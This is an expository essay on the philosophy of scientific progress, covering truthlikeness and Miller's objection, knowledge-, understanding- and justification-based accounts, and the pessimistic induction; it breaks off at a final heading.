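Miller defined two new weather terms. Weather is *Minnesotan* if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and *Arizonan* if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. Anyone who knows whether a day is hot, whether it is Minnesotan and whether it is Arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and whether it is windy, so "hot" and the two new terms can describe all eight combinations of temperature, rain and wind.

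| | In the old terms | Errors | In the new terms | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | hot, rainy, windy | 0 | hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 0 |
| Theory A | cold, rainy, windy | 1 | cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Theory B | cold, dry, still | 3 | cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

In the new terms, B makes one error and A makes three, so their ranking is reversed, even though the weather is the same and the theories seem to be too.

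Logic alone doesn't make either set of terms more basic. To us, "Minnesotan" looks like an artificial compound meaning "hot if and only if rainy", but to someone who had grown up with the new terms, "rainy" would look like a compound meaning "hot if and only if Minnesotan". Mapping Ignorance connects the problem with the ugly duckling theorem, the mathematical result that, roughly, a swan resembles a duck as much as another duck does unless we decide that some properties matter more than others. If scientists claim that their theories have become more similar to the truth, a critic can reply that the similarity depends on which properties they treat as important.

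Miller, a follower of Popper, meant only to attack similarity measures, but his argument also gives relativism strong support. Suppose forecasters abandon theory B and adopt theory A. People who use the old terms will say that the forecasters have made progress, while people who use the new terms will say that they have gone backwards. Unlike Bellarmine and Galileo, who disagreed about what the evidence justified, these two groups will disagree about whether the change was an improvement even if they share the same evidence, standards of justification and beliefs about today's weather. If there is no neutral way to rank their vocabularies, there is no neutral way to rank the theories either, and the defender of progress is left with a kind of relativism.

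The argument is limited, because both groups agree about which statements are true and both rank a completely correct description first. They disagree only about how to rank descriptions that are less than completely correct, but a fallibilist needs that ranking.

### Privileged properties

A realist can reply that some properties are genuine features of the world and others are just products of our definitions. On this view, we should count errors about heat, rain and wind because these terms name genuine properties and Miller's do not. The philosopher David Armstrong thought that we have to learn from developed science which properties are genuine, so our best guess would be the properties named by the basic terms of our best physics.

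This idea has some merit. Rain fills gutters and wind turns windmills, but a hot, rainy day and a cold, dry one share no obvious effect that would give us a reason to group them together. If genuine properties are the ones that enter into causes and effects, experience gives us evidence about which properties are genuine.

We could still be wrong about which distinctions are nature's joints. Aristotelians thought the distinction between natural and forced motion was one of them. A mistake here would affect every later comparison. If we learn only that it is raining, and the old terms are the right ones, we know that theory A is closer to the truth than "cold, dry and windy", because the two theories differ only about rain. We don't know this if Miller's terms are the right ones.

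The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests handling this uncertainty with probabilities. Suppose we are 90 per cent confident that the old terms are the genuine ones and 10 per cent confident that Miller's are. The expected number of errors is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 for theory A, and 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 for theory B. We can therefore judge that A is probably closer to the truth without being certain which properties are genuine. A relativist will ask where the 90 per cent comes from, since people who use Miller's terms will look for causes they can state in those terms.

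If this reply works, it restores a neutral ranking, but it relies on an absolute, the assumption that one way of classifying the world is correct whatever any community thinks. A fallibilist may believe that, but Stump, who rejects all absolutes, could not use the reply.

### Closeness relative to a question

Tichý denied that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities. Turning the true description into theory A takes one change in the old terms but three in the new ones. If a possibility is partly defined by its distance from other possibilities, "cold, rainy, windy" and "cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan" must be different theories, so it is not odd that their scores differ.

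That is hard to believe of two sentences that are true on exactly the same days. It could also mean that physicists who describe mechanics using mass and position have a different theory from those who use mass and momentum, although we would normally call these two versions of one theory.

In *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*, Raclavský defends Tichý against Miller's demand that closeness to the truth survive translation. He thinks this is as absurd as expecting two observers to report the same number for their distance from an object when one measures in metres and the other in yards. But Miller's translation changes which of two theories is further from the truth, while converting metres to yards never changes which of two objects is further away. Raclavský accepts that closeness to the truth is relative to a conceptual system and that no system is privileged. He insists only that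 the result is objective once we have chosen a system and expressed both theories in it, which is much the same as what relativists say about justification.

Niiniluoto also thinks we have to translate rival theories into a common framework before we compare them, but he adds that the comparison matters only when they are rival answers to the same question. A farmer may want to know whether to expect heat, rain and wind, and theory A answers that question better than theory B. If somebody else wants to know whether the day will be hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan, theory B is the better answer. Both people can accept both judgements and disagree only about which question deserves their attention.

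Romero (2026), in *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements*, develops a similar idea for claims about quantities. Romero scores each claim from 0 to 1 by how far it departs from the measured value, then averages the scores, giving more weight to claims that matter more for the problem. This partly answers Norton, because it identifies which parts of a theory are right. But the choice of weights can change which theory scores higher. If we score the three weather claims 1 or 0 and weight them equally, theory A gets 0.67 and "hot, dry and still" gets 0.33. If temperature has a weight of 0.8 and rain and wind have 0.1 each, A gets 0.2 and its rival gets 0.8. Romero admits that there is no unique way to choose the scales and weights. He describes progress as growing accuracy in the respects most relevant to scientists' problems, without any guarantee that science is converging on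 a complete truth.

So a relativist can fairly say that closeness to the truth depends on the choice of question. This is a weaker relativism than Kusch's, because people who choose different questions can still agree about which theory answers each one better. But they can no longer say that science is getting closer to the truth without specifying which question they mean.

### Expected truthlikeness

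In all these examples we knew what the weather was. Laudan objected that scientists do not know the truth and so cannot tell which theory is closer to it. Other critics have argued that measuring closeness to the truth is unnecessary if we can find out the truth and impossible if we can't.

Learning something true can move a person further from the truth. Suppose someone believes that there are either 9 or 20 planets, and then learns, correctly, that there are either 8 or 20. Combining the two, they conclude that there are 20, which is further from the truth than their original belief.

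Niiniluoto's solution is to estimate closeness in the way that we estimate other unknown quantities. List the possible truths *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, and work out how close the theory *g* would be to each one. Then take the average, weighting each possibility by its probability on the evidence *e*:

ver(*g* | *e*) = Σ P(*h*ᵢ | *e*) × Tr(*g*, *h*ᵢ)

Here Tr(*g*, *h*ᵢ) is how close *g* is to the truth if *h*ᵢ is true, and ver is the expected truthlikeness of *g*. For example, let closeness be the fraction of the three weather claims that a theory gets right. Suppose forecasters know that tomorrow will be hot and think only three kinds of weather are possible.

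| Possible truth | Probability | Closeness of A | Closeness of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot, rainy, windy | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 |
| hot, rainy, still | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| hot, dry, still | 0.2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Expected truthlikeness | | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The forecasters know that both theories are false, because both predict cold. Each therefore has a probability of zero, but A has the higher expected truthlikeness, so moving from B to A looks like progress. A fallibilist can use expected truthlikeness to compare two theories while expecting both to be false.

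The estimate can be wrong. Suppose a weather station with broken instruments reports dry, still air, and the forecasters change their probabilities to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. A's expected truthlikeness falls to 0.13 and B's rises to 0.53. If the day turns out hot, rainy and windy, A was closer to the truth than B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes real progress, an increase in actual closeness to the truth, from estimated progress, an increase in expected closeness. It says that estimating closeness is as difficult as the problem of induction, because both the evidence and the probabilities may be misleading.

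The method also has Miller's problem. If the forecasters keep the original probabilities but count errors in Miller's terms, the two results swap, so A gets 0.23 and B gets 0.43. They cannot determine which terms to use by gathering more evidence about tomorrow's weather.

Finally, the forecasters may have left the truth off their list. Lyons's deep competitors are a reason to think scientists often do this. Suppose the forecasters reserve a probability of 0.4 for possibilities they haven't thought of and scale down the others proportionally. The listed possibilities now contribute 0.26 to A's total and 0.14 to B's. A stays ahead unless B scores more than 0.3 higher on average across the unlisted possibilities. So unknown possibilities do not necessarily overturn an estimate of progress, but nobody can calculate how close a theory is to a possibility nobody has described.

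The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Expected Truthlikeness* explains that, in a simple language that can describe only a finite number of kinds of individual, expected truthlikeness approaches actual truthlikeness as evidence accumulates, provided that every kind that exists eventually turns up. The proof requires suitable starting probabilities and takes the language as given. Real theories are much harder to treat this way. The dissertation *Truthlikeness for deterministic and probabilistic laws* extends Niiniluoto's approach to numerical laws and finds counterexamples to an existing definition, but Mapping Ignorance reports no significant progress in calculating the estimated truthlikeness of actual scientific theories.

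A rough estimate is sometimes enough to show that one theory is closer to the truth than another. On Asimov's scale, the flat theory would be closer to the truth than the spherical one only if the earth's surface fell by less than 4 inches in the first mile. Anyone who is confident that it falls further can be just as confident that the spherical theory was an improvement, even if they don't know the earth's exact shape. But Thomson's electrons and those of quantum theory differ in more than the value of one quantity, so physicists who want to call the later theory closer to the truth have to decide which features of electrons to compare and how much weight to give each.

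## Progress as knowledge, understanding, solved problems or justification

If progress consisted of something other than getting closer to the truth, physicists could avoid comparing theories of the electron feature by feature. Philosophers have proposed that it consists instead of solving problems, gaining knowledge, gaining understanding, or changing what the evidence justifies. These accounts differ greatly in how much error they allow. If progress means solving problems or changing what the evidence justifies, science could progress even if every theory scientists accept were false. If it means gaining knowledge, scientists have to learn at least some truths and have good reason to believe them.

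These proposals concern what *constitutes* progress rather than what *promotes* it. A change constitutes progress if it is an improvement in its own right, whatever happens later, and promotes progress if it makes later improvements more likely. A bigger telescope promotes progress in astronomy, while a more accurate theory of planetary orbits may constitute it. Something that only promotes progress can still matter more than something that constitutes it. In *Promoting Scientific Progress*, the philosopher Dellsén gives the example of the randomised controlled trial, in which researchers assign patients to treatments by chance. It has surely contributed more to science than any single theory established with it.

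### Solved problems

Thomas Kuhn and Larry Laudan held that science progresses when its unsolved problems become fewer or less important. Scientists can achieve this by solving a problem or by showing that it was never a genuine problem. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Laudan included both empirical problems, such as why the planets sometimes seem to move backwards, and conceptual ones, such as a contradiction within a theory. He did not require the problem or its solution to correspond to anything real.

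Around 1970, for instance, chemists published hundreds of papers on polywater, a supposed form of water thicker than the ordinary kind. Most now think sweat had contaminated the samples. *Scientific Progress* (Rowbottom 2023) describes the papers as apparently a step backwards. But on Laudan's account, a chemist who explained polywater's thickness to colleagues' satisfaction had solved a problem and so made progress. The chemists who showed that there was no such substance also made progress, by eliminating the problem. Anyone who thinks progress requires getting some facts right will count only the second achievement as progress.

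Laudan's account also needs a way to weigh problems. Chemists who believed in phlogiston could explain why metals resemble one another, since they thought all metals contained it. Their successors lost that explanation but could explain why metals gain weight when they burn. Whether this was progress depends on how much each problem matters, just as a theory's closeness to the truth can depend on which features we compare.

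### Knowledge

In 2007 the philosopher Alexander Bird proposed that science progresses exactly when scientific knowledge accumulates. Bird holds that knowledge requires a belief that is both true and justified, meaning that evidence or reasons make it reasonable to hold.

Bird's main argument concerns René Blondlot, a French physicist who announced in 1903 that he had discovered a new kind of radiation, N-rays. They do not exist, and his reasons for believing in them were bad. But if physicists now found rays that fitted his description, his belief would have been true by luck. If progress were just gaining true beliefs, Blondlot would then have made progress, which Bird thinks is clearly wrong.

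Rowbottom replied that Blondlot also had many false beliefs about his experiments, which might outweigh the true belief. Bird answered that people who find the example convincing are not thinking about those other beliefs. Neither philosopher can strengthen his argument much more with an imaginary case, because people's intuitions about it differ.

The early Copernicans may provide a real example. Crupi (2023), in *The case of early Copernicanism*, reports that much historical and philosophical research has converged on the view that Copernicans up to Kepler and Galileo were right without having compelling reasons. If so, astronomers who concluded that the earth moves got closer to the truth without yet knowing that it moves. Bird would have to say that this change of belief promoted progress, by leading astronomers to look for better evidence, but was not itself progress.

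Bird also has to explain how scientists can progress through false theories, since nobody can know a falsehood. Atomic theory, for example, improved through a series of false theories. John Dalton thought that atoms were indivisible. J. J. Thomson put electrons inside them, in a positively charged substance. Ernest Rutherford moved the positive charge into a small nucleus, and Niels Bohr restricted the electrons to orbits with fixed energies. Bird answers that a statement such as "Bohr's theory is approximately true" can be completely true, so physicists can know it. As theories improve, physicists learn that the latest one is a closer approximation to the truth.

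Dellsén and Norton, in *The Epistemic Mismatch Problem*, doubt that scientists often have such beliefs. (James Norton is not the Norton who defends inductive fallibilism.) To have them, physicists would need precise concepts of degrees of approximate truth. They would also have to estimate the right degree for each theory, remember it, and have good grounds for the estimate. Dellsén and Norton accept that scientists can have such beliefs when they measure a single quantity within a margin of error, as with the speed of light.

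In 1862 Léon Foucault measured the speed of light at 298,000 kilometres per second and thought he was within 500 kilometres per second of the true figure. The modern value is 299,792, so his claim was false even with its margin of error. At most he knew something vaguer, for example that the speed was within 1 per cent of his result.

Bird could say instead that physicists only need to know that Bohr's theory is *more* accurate than Rutherford's. But that could be true even if both were wildly inaccurate. This reply would also mean that if physicists forgot about Rutherford's theory, they would lose some knowledge and science would go backwards. Another suggestion is that anyone who believes Bohr's theory outright thereby believes that it is at least roughly true. But they have inferred this from a falsehood, so they don't know it, just as someone who reads noon from a stopped clock at noon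 doesn't know the time.

Dellsén and Norton sketch an alternative on which scientists progress by getting closer to knowledge, through well-supported belief in theories that are increasingly near the truth. This leaves much more room for error, but on this view progress no longer consists of accumulating knowledge. It may also be hard to say exactly what scientists know at a given stage. In *Scientific Progress and Modern Cosmology*, Dürr and Dellsén conclude from the history of cosmology since 1917 that the field's content and evidence are spread over a wide web of beliefs.

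### Understanding

In *Understanding scientific progress*, Dellsén (2021) proposes that science progresses when research makes information publicly available that enables people to understand something better. Understanding a phenomenon means grasping a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of what it does and does not depend on.

One of his examples is an object attached to a spring. If *m* is the object's mass, *k* the stiffness of the spring and *x* the distance by which someone has stretched it, the object's acceleration on release is

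*a* = −*kx* / *m*

The formula shows that the object's acceleration depends on its mass, its distance from equilibrium and the spring's stiffness, but not on the object's volume. It is false of real springs because it ignores friction. Adding friction to the model improves our understanding of the object's motion, but even the simple model helps us understand it better than no model does.

The example also shows how understanding can improve without any theory getting closer to the truth. The formula follows from two laws that physicists already accepted, so deriving it adds nothing to the content of those laws. People can also learn a truth without understanding anything better. Between 2000 and 2009, Americans' consumption of margarine rose and fell almost exactly in step with the divorce rate in Maine. If this was a coincidence, knowing about it doesn't help us understand what either quantity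 depends on.

Dellsén thinks that deliberate falsehoods can help too. Physicists often derive Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas, by assuming that its molecules never collide. They could instead use the true assumption that the molecules do collide but the effects balance out. He suggests that they keep the false one because it vividly conveys that collisions make no difference to the law.

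But physicists who use this shortcut know that molecules collide, and what they learn from it is true, so using it is very different from believing in phlogiston. The spring is better evidence that people can progress while making a mistake, because someone who had never heard of friction could still learn from the simple formula how acceleration depends on mass.

The account is stricter than Laudan's, because explaining the supposed behaviour of polywater, which does not exist, could not improve anyone's understanding of it. The definition also leaves open how to weigh a more accurate model against a more comprehensive one.

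Dellsén holds that people can understand things with a model they are not justified in believing. *Understanding and scientific progress*, a 2022 article in Synthese, disputes this and argues that people in the cases he relies on generally have neither knowledge nor understanding. If that is right, his account faces the same difficulties he raises for Bird's.

### The case against requiring justification

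In *Scientific Progress Without Justification*, Dellsén argues that progress would be implausibly rare if scientists could make it only by adopting justified theories. He describes three common situations in which they may lack justification.

The first is a poor track record. Suppose the scientists in some field know that they have repeatedly accepted theories that proved radically false, and that their methods have not improved much since. They then have reason to distrust even plentiful evidence for their latest theory, and may be unjustified in believing it. If so, on Bird's account they make no progress by adopting the theory, however accurate it is. This is awkward for anyone who, like George, wants scientists to think about past error, because teaching chemists how often their predecessors were wrong could halt their progress even if their theories stayed the same.

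The second situation arises when scientists unify several theories. Authors often apologise in a preface for any remaining mistakes, even though they believe every statement in the book. Suppose a book makes 50 independent claims, and the author has checked each one well enough to give it a probability of 0.99. The probability that all of them are true is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

If a justified belief needs a probability of at least 0.9, the author is justified in believing each claim but not in believing the whole book. Eleven such claims are enough to bring the probability that all of them are true below 0.9. Philosophers call this the preface paradox.

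Dellsén applies it to three laws about gases. Boyle's law (1662) says that at a fixed temperature *T*, the pressure *P* of a gas is inversely proportional to its volume *V*. Charles's law (about 1780) says that at a fixed pressure, volume is proportional to temperature. Avogadro's law (1811) says that at a fixed temperature and pressure, volume is proportional to the amount of gas, *n*. In 1834 the ideal gas law combined them, with *R* as a constant:

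*PV* = *nRT*

If the three laws were independent and each had a probability of 0.95, the probability that all three were true would be about 0.86. Chemists might then have been justified in believing each of the three but not the ideal gas law, and on Bird's account they would have made no progress by accepting it. Yet the ideal gas law seems a model case of progress because it unites the other three. Dellsén admits that the real history may not fit this description, but his argument needs only one case that does.

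He also says, mistakenly, that the three laws together do not imply the ideal gas law. By Avogadro's law, *V* equals *n* times a quantity that depends only on *T* and *P*. Boyle's law makes that quantity inversely proportional to *P*, and Charles's law makes it proportional to *T*, so *V* = *nRT*/*P*. The correction helps him, because the ideal gas law is then exactly like the author's book, no more probable than its parts taken together.

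Bird could reply that chemists learned some consequences of the ideal gas law even if they did not know the whole law. To predict how a fixed amount of gas expands as it rises into thinner, colder air, they need only Boyle's and Charles's laws, and both are true with a probability of just over 0.9. Dellsén objects that on this reading scientists could adopt any number of falsehoods and still progress, as long as they learned one new truth.

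Disagreement creates the third situation. Many philosophers think that people should become less confident when someone equally well informed and competent disagrees with them. In the early nineteenth century, most physicists followed Newton in thinking that light consists of particles. Between 1815 and 1818, Augustin-Jean Fresnel developed a wave theory, which correctly predicted a bright spot at the centre of a disc's shadow. It slowly won support, and by the 1830s Newton's theory had few defenders left. Suppose that at some point in the 1820s physicists were evenly divided, and that their evidence was only just strong enough to justify either view. Once they noticed the division, neither side would have been justified. On Bird's account, disagreement alone would have kept the physicists who had accepted Fresnel's theory from making progress until their opponents dwindled.

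This holds only if the evidence was barely strong enough. Physicists who had seen the bright spot might have had more evidence than they needed.

Dellsén also argues that if progress required justification, researchers who wanted to make progress would avoid unifying theories and subjects on which their predecessors had been badly wrong. But Bird can reply by distinguishing between constituting and promoting progress. A physicist who proposes a radical theory on weak evidence gives others something to test, and so makes later knowledge more likely. Bird can therefore recommend the same research as Dellsén, but he has to say that the progress came only when the evidence did, which could be decades later in the case of the Copernicans.

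### Stegenga's account of progress as change in justification

Stegenga (2024), in *Justifying scientific progress*, takes almost the opposite view, that progress requires only a change in justification, whether or not anyone gets closer to the truth. This justification belongs to a community of scientists rather than to one person.

Stegenga uses the example of the astronomers who worked for centuries with Ptolemy's earth-centred system. He holds that their models were all false and were not getting closer to the truth, yet the astronomers seem to have made some progress. He attributes this to their changing the justification for various hypotheses about how the heavenly bodies move.

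Astronomers who put the earth in the wrong place may still have got closer to the truth. They could predict where Mars would appear next month, and more accurate predictions are closer to the truth about positions in the sky. But the example shows that Stegenga allows any amount of error.

He speaks of change rather than increase because he thinks every change in justification involves an increase. If an observation raises the probability of a hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.7, it lowers the probability that the hypothesis is false from 0.5 to 0.3. Any evidence that changes the probability of a hypothesis therefore increases the justification for either the hypothesis or its negation.

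Dellsén and Norton, in *Dejustifying Scientific Progress*, raise four objections to Stegenga's account. One is that evidence can mislead. European naturalists of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries had a great deal of evidence that no mammal lays eggs, because they had never encountered the platypus, which lives in Australia. On Stegenga's account, collecting more of this evidence was as progressive as collecting evidence for a true claim, provided it changed the justification by the same amount.

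Scientists can also lose evidence. If a server fails and nobody can remember what the data on it showed, some hypothesis may become less justified. If any change in justification counts as progress, then this loss is progress, and deliberately deleting whole archives would also advance science.

A third objection is that oscillation counts as extra progress. Suppose one community's probability for a hypothesis rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.8, while another's goes from 0.5 to 0.7, back to 0.6, and then to 0.8. The changes add up to 0.3 in the first community and 0.5 in the second, so the second counts as having made more progress, even though both started at 0.5 and ended at 0.8.

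Finally, science could never go backwards. The reverse of a change is another change, so undoing an advance would count as another advance. It would then be hard to explain why scientists take precautions against fraud and data loss.

The platypus objection is stronger than the oscillation and vandal objections. Stegenga does not say in his article how to measure the *amount* of progress, so he could reject the oscillation argument by counting only the net change. He could deal with the vandal by requiring scientists to gain evidence. But neither revision would help with the platypus, because the naturalists did gain evidence and their net change was towards a falsehood.

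He might rightly insist that the naturalists were doing good science, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the quality of research, which depends on how skilfully people do it, from progress, which depends on the result. A careless researcher can, by luck, make more progress than a careful one. Justification therefore seems a better measure of quality than of progress.

Stegenga does not seem to have published a separate reply to the four objections. In *Heart of Science* (2026), which has a chapter on progress, he still holds that we should judge scientific work by how well scientists justify their claims. He now says that science aims at common knowledge, meaning findings that scientists share and can justify to one another, but that good science need not achieve this aim.

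Dellsén and Norton suggest a different account based on justification, without endorsing it. On this account, science progresses on a question when the justification for its true answer increases, whether or not anyone believes that answer. If new evidence raises the probability of the true answer from 0.1 to 0.4, scientists have made progress, even if most of them still believe a false answer. Misleading evidence and lost data would usually set them back. Ptolemy's followers made progress on any question for which their successful predictions supported the true answer.

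### Whether scientists must be able to tell that they are progressing

Laudan and Stegenga would object that scientists cannot be sure which answer is true, and so cannot be sure they are making progress in this sense. Laudan, who rejected truth as a utopian aim, thought an account of progress should help scientists decide what to work on, and that it cannot do so if they cannot tell when they are progressing. Stegenga wants scientists to be able to recognise progress as easily as a baker recognises that bread is rising.

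Dellsén and Norton answer that we do not ask this of other kinds of improvement. The balance of power between men and women in a society may shift so subtly that sociologists can confirm the change only decades later. The change was still an improvement when it happened, and people at the time could reasonably estimate whether things were getting better.

Dellsén explains how such estimates can guide decisions. Let *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on be the ways in which science might develop, and let *ρ*(*D*ᵢ) be the amount of progress in each. A scientist who is considering some action *E*, such as an experiment, can compare two sums:

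with *E*: Σ *ρ*(*D*ᵢ) × Cr(if *E* happened, *D*ᵢ would follow)

otherwise: Σ *ρ*(*D*ᵢ) × Cr(*D*ᵢ)

Cr stands for the scientist's degree of confidence. It is reasonable to expect the action to promote progress if the first sum is larger.

Suppose finding a much better theory would be worth 10 units of progress and failing to find one would be worth nothing. A team thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of finding one if it runs an experiment and a 20 per cent chance otherwise. The expected progress is 6 units with the experiment and 2 without it, so the team should run the experiment. But suppose the detector has an unnoticed fault, and the real chance of success with the experiment is only 10 per cent. The experiment's expected progress is then only 1 unit, and running it will probably set the team back, although the decision to run it was still reasonable.

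This answers the demand for certainty, but not Laudan's more serious claim that scientists have no good evidence about how close their theories are to the truth. If that claim is correct, the figure of 60 per cent has no basis.

Kuhn avoided that difficulty by measuring progress from where scientists started. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a traveller who wants only to get as far as possible from Helsinki. That traveller can always tell how the journey is going, whereas one bound for San Francisco has to know how much of the way remains.

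Bakshi, in *on scientific progress*, also prefers to measure progress from the present state of science. He rejects the distinction between what constitutes progress and what promotes it, partly because he thinks philosophers who use it undervalue methods and equipment. Physicists could not have detected the Higgs boson, for instance, without the superconducting magnets in the Large Hadron Collider. But distance from the starting point is not enough, since chemists who took up the mistaken idea of polywater also moved away from where they had been.

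Changes in justification may also be harder to recognise than Stegenga hopes, because scientists can misjudge how strong their evidence is. Hubble may have done so with his estimates of the distances to galaxies.

The choice between these views affects the objection about motivation. Researchers who accept Laudan's account can often see that they are making progress, even if they expect all their theories to prove false. They therefore have the recognisable goal that, according to the objection, people need. But the chemists who explained polywater could have had the same satisfaction, and a researcher like Planck, who wanted to find out what the world is really like, would probably not be content with it. If progress requires some truth, researchers have to rely on reasonable expectations without any guarantee of success, much as doctors do when they treat a disease they cannot always cure.

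Relativists already measure progress by a community's own standards, so they can accept an account on which the community's judgement settles which problems it has solved. If progress requires truth, the community's judgement cannot settle whether it has made progress, because its members may be satisfied with a wrong answer. A relativist will reply that the members still have to use their own standards to estimate how close they are to the truth. That is correct, but a mistaken estimate does not change how close they are.

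A further question is why anyone should count truth, or understanding, as an improvement. Rowbottom argues that science has no aims and that claims about progress can be true only as expressions of somebody's preferences. Dellsén, in *Normative, but Aimless*, agrees that science probably has no aims but denies that such aims would determine what counts as progress. For example, a man who sets out to ruin his health and succeeds has achieved his aim, but his health has not progressed. Dellsén adds that claims about scientific progress are no less objective than other claims about what is better or worse, which a relativist about all values could accept.

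Fallibilists who want to say that science is getting closer to the truth, and not just solving problems by its own standards, depend on estimates of how close its theories are to the truth. How far they can trust those estimates depends partly on how often earlier scientists with similarly good evidence turned out to be wrong.

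## Whether past errors discredit present theories

In the 1890s, writers in Paris declared science bankrupt after noticing how often scientists changed their theories. Leo Tolstoy wrote in 1893 that some of what people then called science would one day look like medieval scholasticism, and that nobody had a right to suppose his own century was an exception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, the physiologist Charles Richet answered with a case in which scientists had been too pessimistic. In 1823 two researchers were almost certain that nobody would ever isolate the colouring matter of blood, but forty years later others had isolated haemoglobin.

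Philosophers now call Tolstoy's type of argument the pessimistic induction: because many successful past theories proved false, present ones probably are too.

### Laudan's list

The best-known version of this argument is in Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981). He was attacking realists such as Hilary Putnam, who argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. Laudan listed twelve theories that had made confirmed predictions and explained a wide range of phenomena, but whose central terms, we now believe, refer to nothing. He argued that if there is no phlogiston, the phlogiston theory cannot be even approximately true. He guessed that for every highly successful past theory whose central terms referred to real things, one could find half a dozen whose terms did not.

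| Theory | A success | What later scientists kept | What they gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phlogiston | Joseph Priestley correctly expected that heating a metal's calx (now called its oxide) in "inflammable air" would restore the metal | Burning a metal and recovering it from its calx are opposite processes | The substance that burning was supposed to release |
| Caloric, a weightless fluid of heat | Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated the speed of sound | Sudden compression heats air | The fluid |
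| The optical ether, a medium filling all space | The bright spot in a disc's shadow | Fresnel's equations for reflected and refracted light | The medium |

Laplace's success was impressive. Newton had calculated the speed of sound as √(*P*/*ρ*), where *P* is the pressure of the air and *ρ* its density. At freezing point that gives about 280 metres per second, but sound really travels at about 331. Laplace realised that a sound wave compresses air too quickly for the heat to escape, and that the warmed air pushes back harder. The speed is then

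*v* = √(*γP* / *ρ*)

where *γ* is about 1.4 for air, and the result is 331. Laplace thought that the compression squeezed out caloric hidden in the air.

Fresnel's equations have lasted too. When light strikes a surface head-on, the fraction reflected is

*R* = ((*n*₁ − *n*₂) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂))²

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the refractive indices of the two materials. For air (1) and glass (1.5) this gives 4 per cent, and physicists still use the formula although they no longer believe in the ether. Laudan thought it would be hard to find more successful theories in the early nineteenth century than those that relied on ethers. Atomism, which did describe real things, was a dismal failure by comparison.

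### Induction or counterexamples

Philosophers disagree about what Laudan's list was meant to prove. On the usual reading, he was arguing as follows.

1. Most successful past theories were not even approximately true.
2. Present theories are successful in much the same way.
3. So present theories are probably not even approximately true.

Peter Lewis showed in 2001 that most successful past theories can be false even if success is a good sign of truth. Suppose scientists propose a thousand theories, of which only 20 are true. All 20 succeed, as do 49 (5 per cent) of the false ones. Of the 69 successful theories, 71 per cent are false. Yet a successful theory has a 29 per cent chance of being true, compared with 2 per cent for a theory picked at random. Most of the successful theories are false only because so few of the proposed theories were true.

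A pessimist can accept this arithmetic and answer that a 29 per cent chance of being true is no reason to believe a theory. Realists therefore have to show that scientists now start with better candidates or test them harder. If 500 of the thousand candidates were true, 95 per cent of the successful ones would be true.

Other critics doubt that Laudan's examples are typical. Moti Mizrahi collected 124 theories, picked 40 at random, and classed 72 per cent of them as accepted and only 15 per cent as abandoned. But scientists may yet abandon a theory they accept today. A random sample of people born since 1960 would also contain mostly living people, but that wouldn't show that most of them will never die.

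In *Scientific Realism*, Lyons (2015) avoids these problems by using the past cases as counterexamples. He thinks Laudan's 1981 paper should be read this way too, though he notes that Laudan endorsed the induction in books published before and after it.

1. If successful theories are approximately true, then no successful theory is so wrong that it cannot be approximately true.
2. Some successful theories, such as those on the list, are that wrong.
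3. So it is false that successful theories are approximately true.

Lyons's list need not be representative, because he draws no conclusion about how many present theories are false. Park (2019) replies in *In Defense of Realism and Selectivism from Lyons's Objections* that realists claim only that *most* successful theories are approximately true. Doctors similarly rely on a blood test that sometimes gives a positive result for a healthy patient.

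Lyons responds to this retreat by arguing that we can list successful theories that were badly wrong, but cannot count any theory in favour of realism without assuming that realism is correct. He concludes that the evidence favours the opposite hypothesis, that successful theories are unlikely to be approximately true. But a count that can include only failures will favour pessimism however rare failures are. If 500 of 525 successful theories were true and scientists had shown the other 25 to be false, Lyons would count 25 cases against realism and none for it.

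His counterexamples are stronger evidence against Putnam's claim that success without truth would be a miracle. Laplace calculated the speed of sound correctly while believing in a fluid that does not exist, and realists need to explain how he could. Lyons (2025), in a short book also called *Scientific Realism*, ends by restating his position that science seeks truth. Holding this position does not require believing that science has found any.

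### Stanford's unconceived alternatives

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford gave a different reason to expect that present theories will be replaced. Scientists often accept a theory because it beats every rival they can think of. This reliably leads to the truth only if the truth, or something near it, is among the candidates. Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that their evidence supported equally well and that later scientists accepted. He concluded that present theories probably have such alternatives too.

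One of Stanford's main examples is Charles Darwin's theory of inheritance. Darwin supposed that every part of the body throws off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material, which the parent's body merely passes on. Similarly, physicists who believed in the ether took it for granted that a wave needs a medium to travel through, so they saw evidence that light is a wave as evidence for a medium.

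Brigandt (2007) explains in a review that scientists overlook any particular alternative only until somebody proposes it, but that they are always overlooking some. These alternatives are also harder to dismiss than the competitors Lyons constructs, because later scientists came to believe them.

Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don’t know can’t hurt you*, replies that Stanford's argument adds no new threat to realism. If our theory's replacement will keep the parts that we have reason to believe, it does not matter that nobody has thought of it yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that unconceived theories threaten realism only if they are radically different from present ones, and that Stanford still needs the pessimist's historical evidence of radical change to show that they will be.

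Some realists have also suggested that modern scientific communities are less likely than earlier ones to miss good alternatives. Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, argues that they are more likely to. Scientists now depend on peer reviewers for grants and publication and often work on very large projects, which discourages them from pursuing unorthodox theories. If he is right, a hundred thousand physicists may explore fewer fundamental alternatives than one would expect from their number.

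### Whether the successful parts survived

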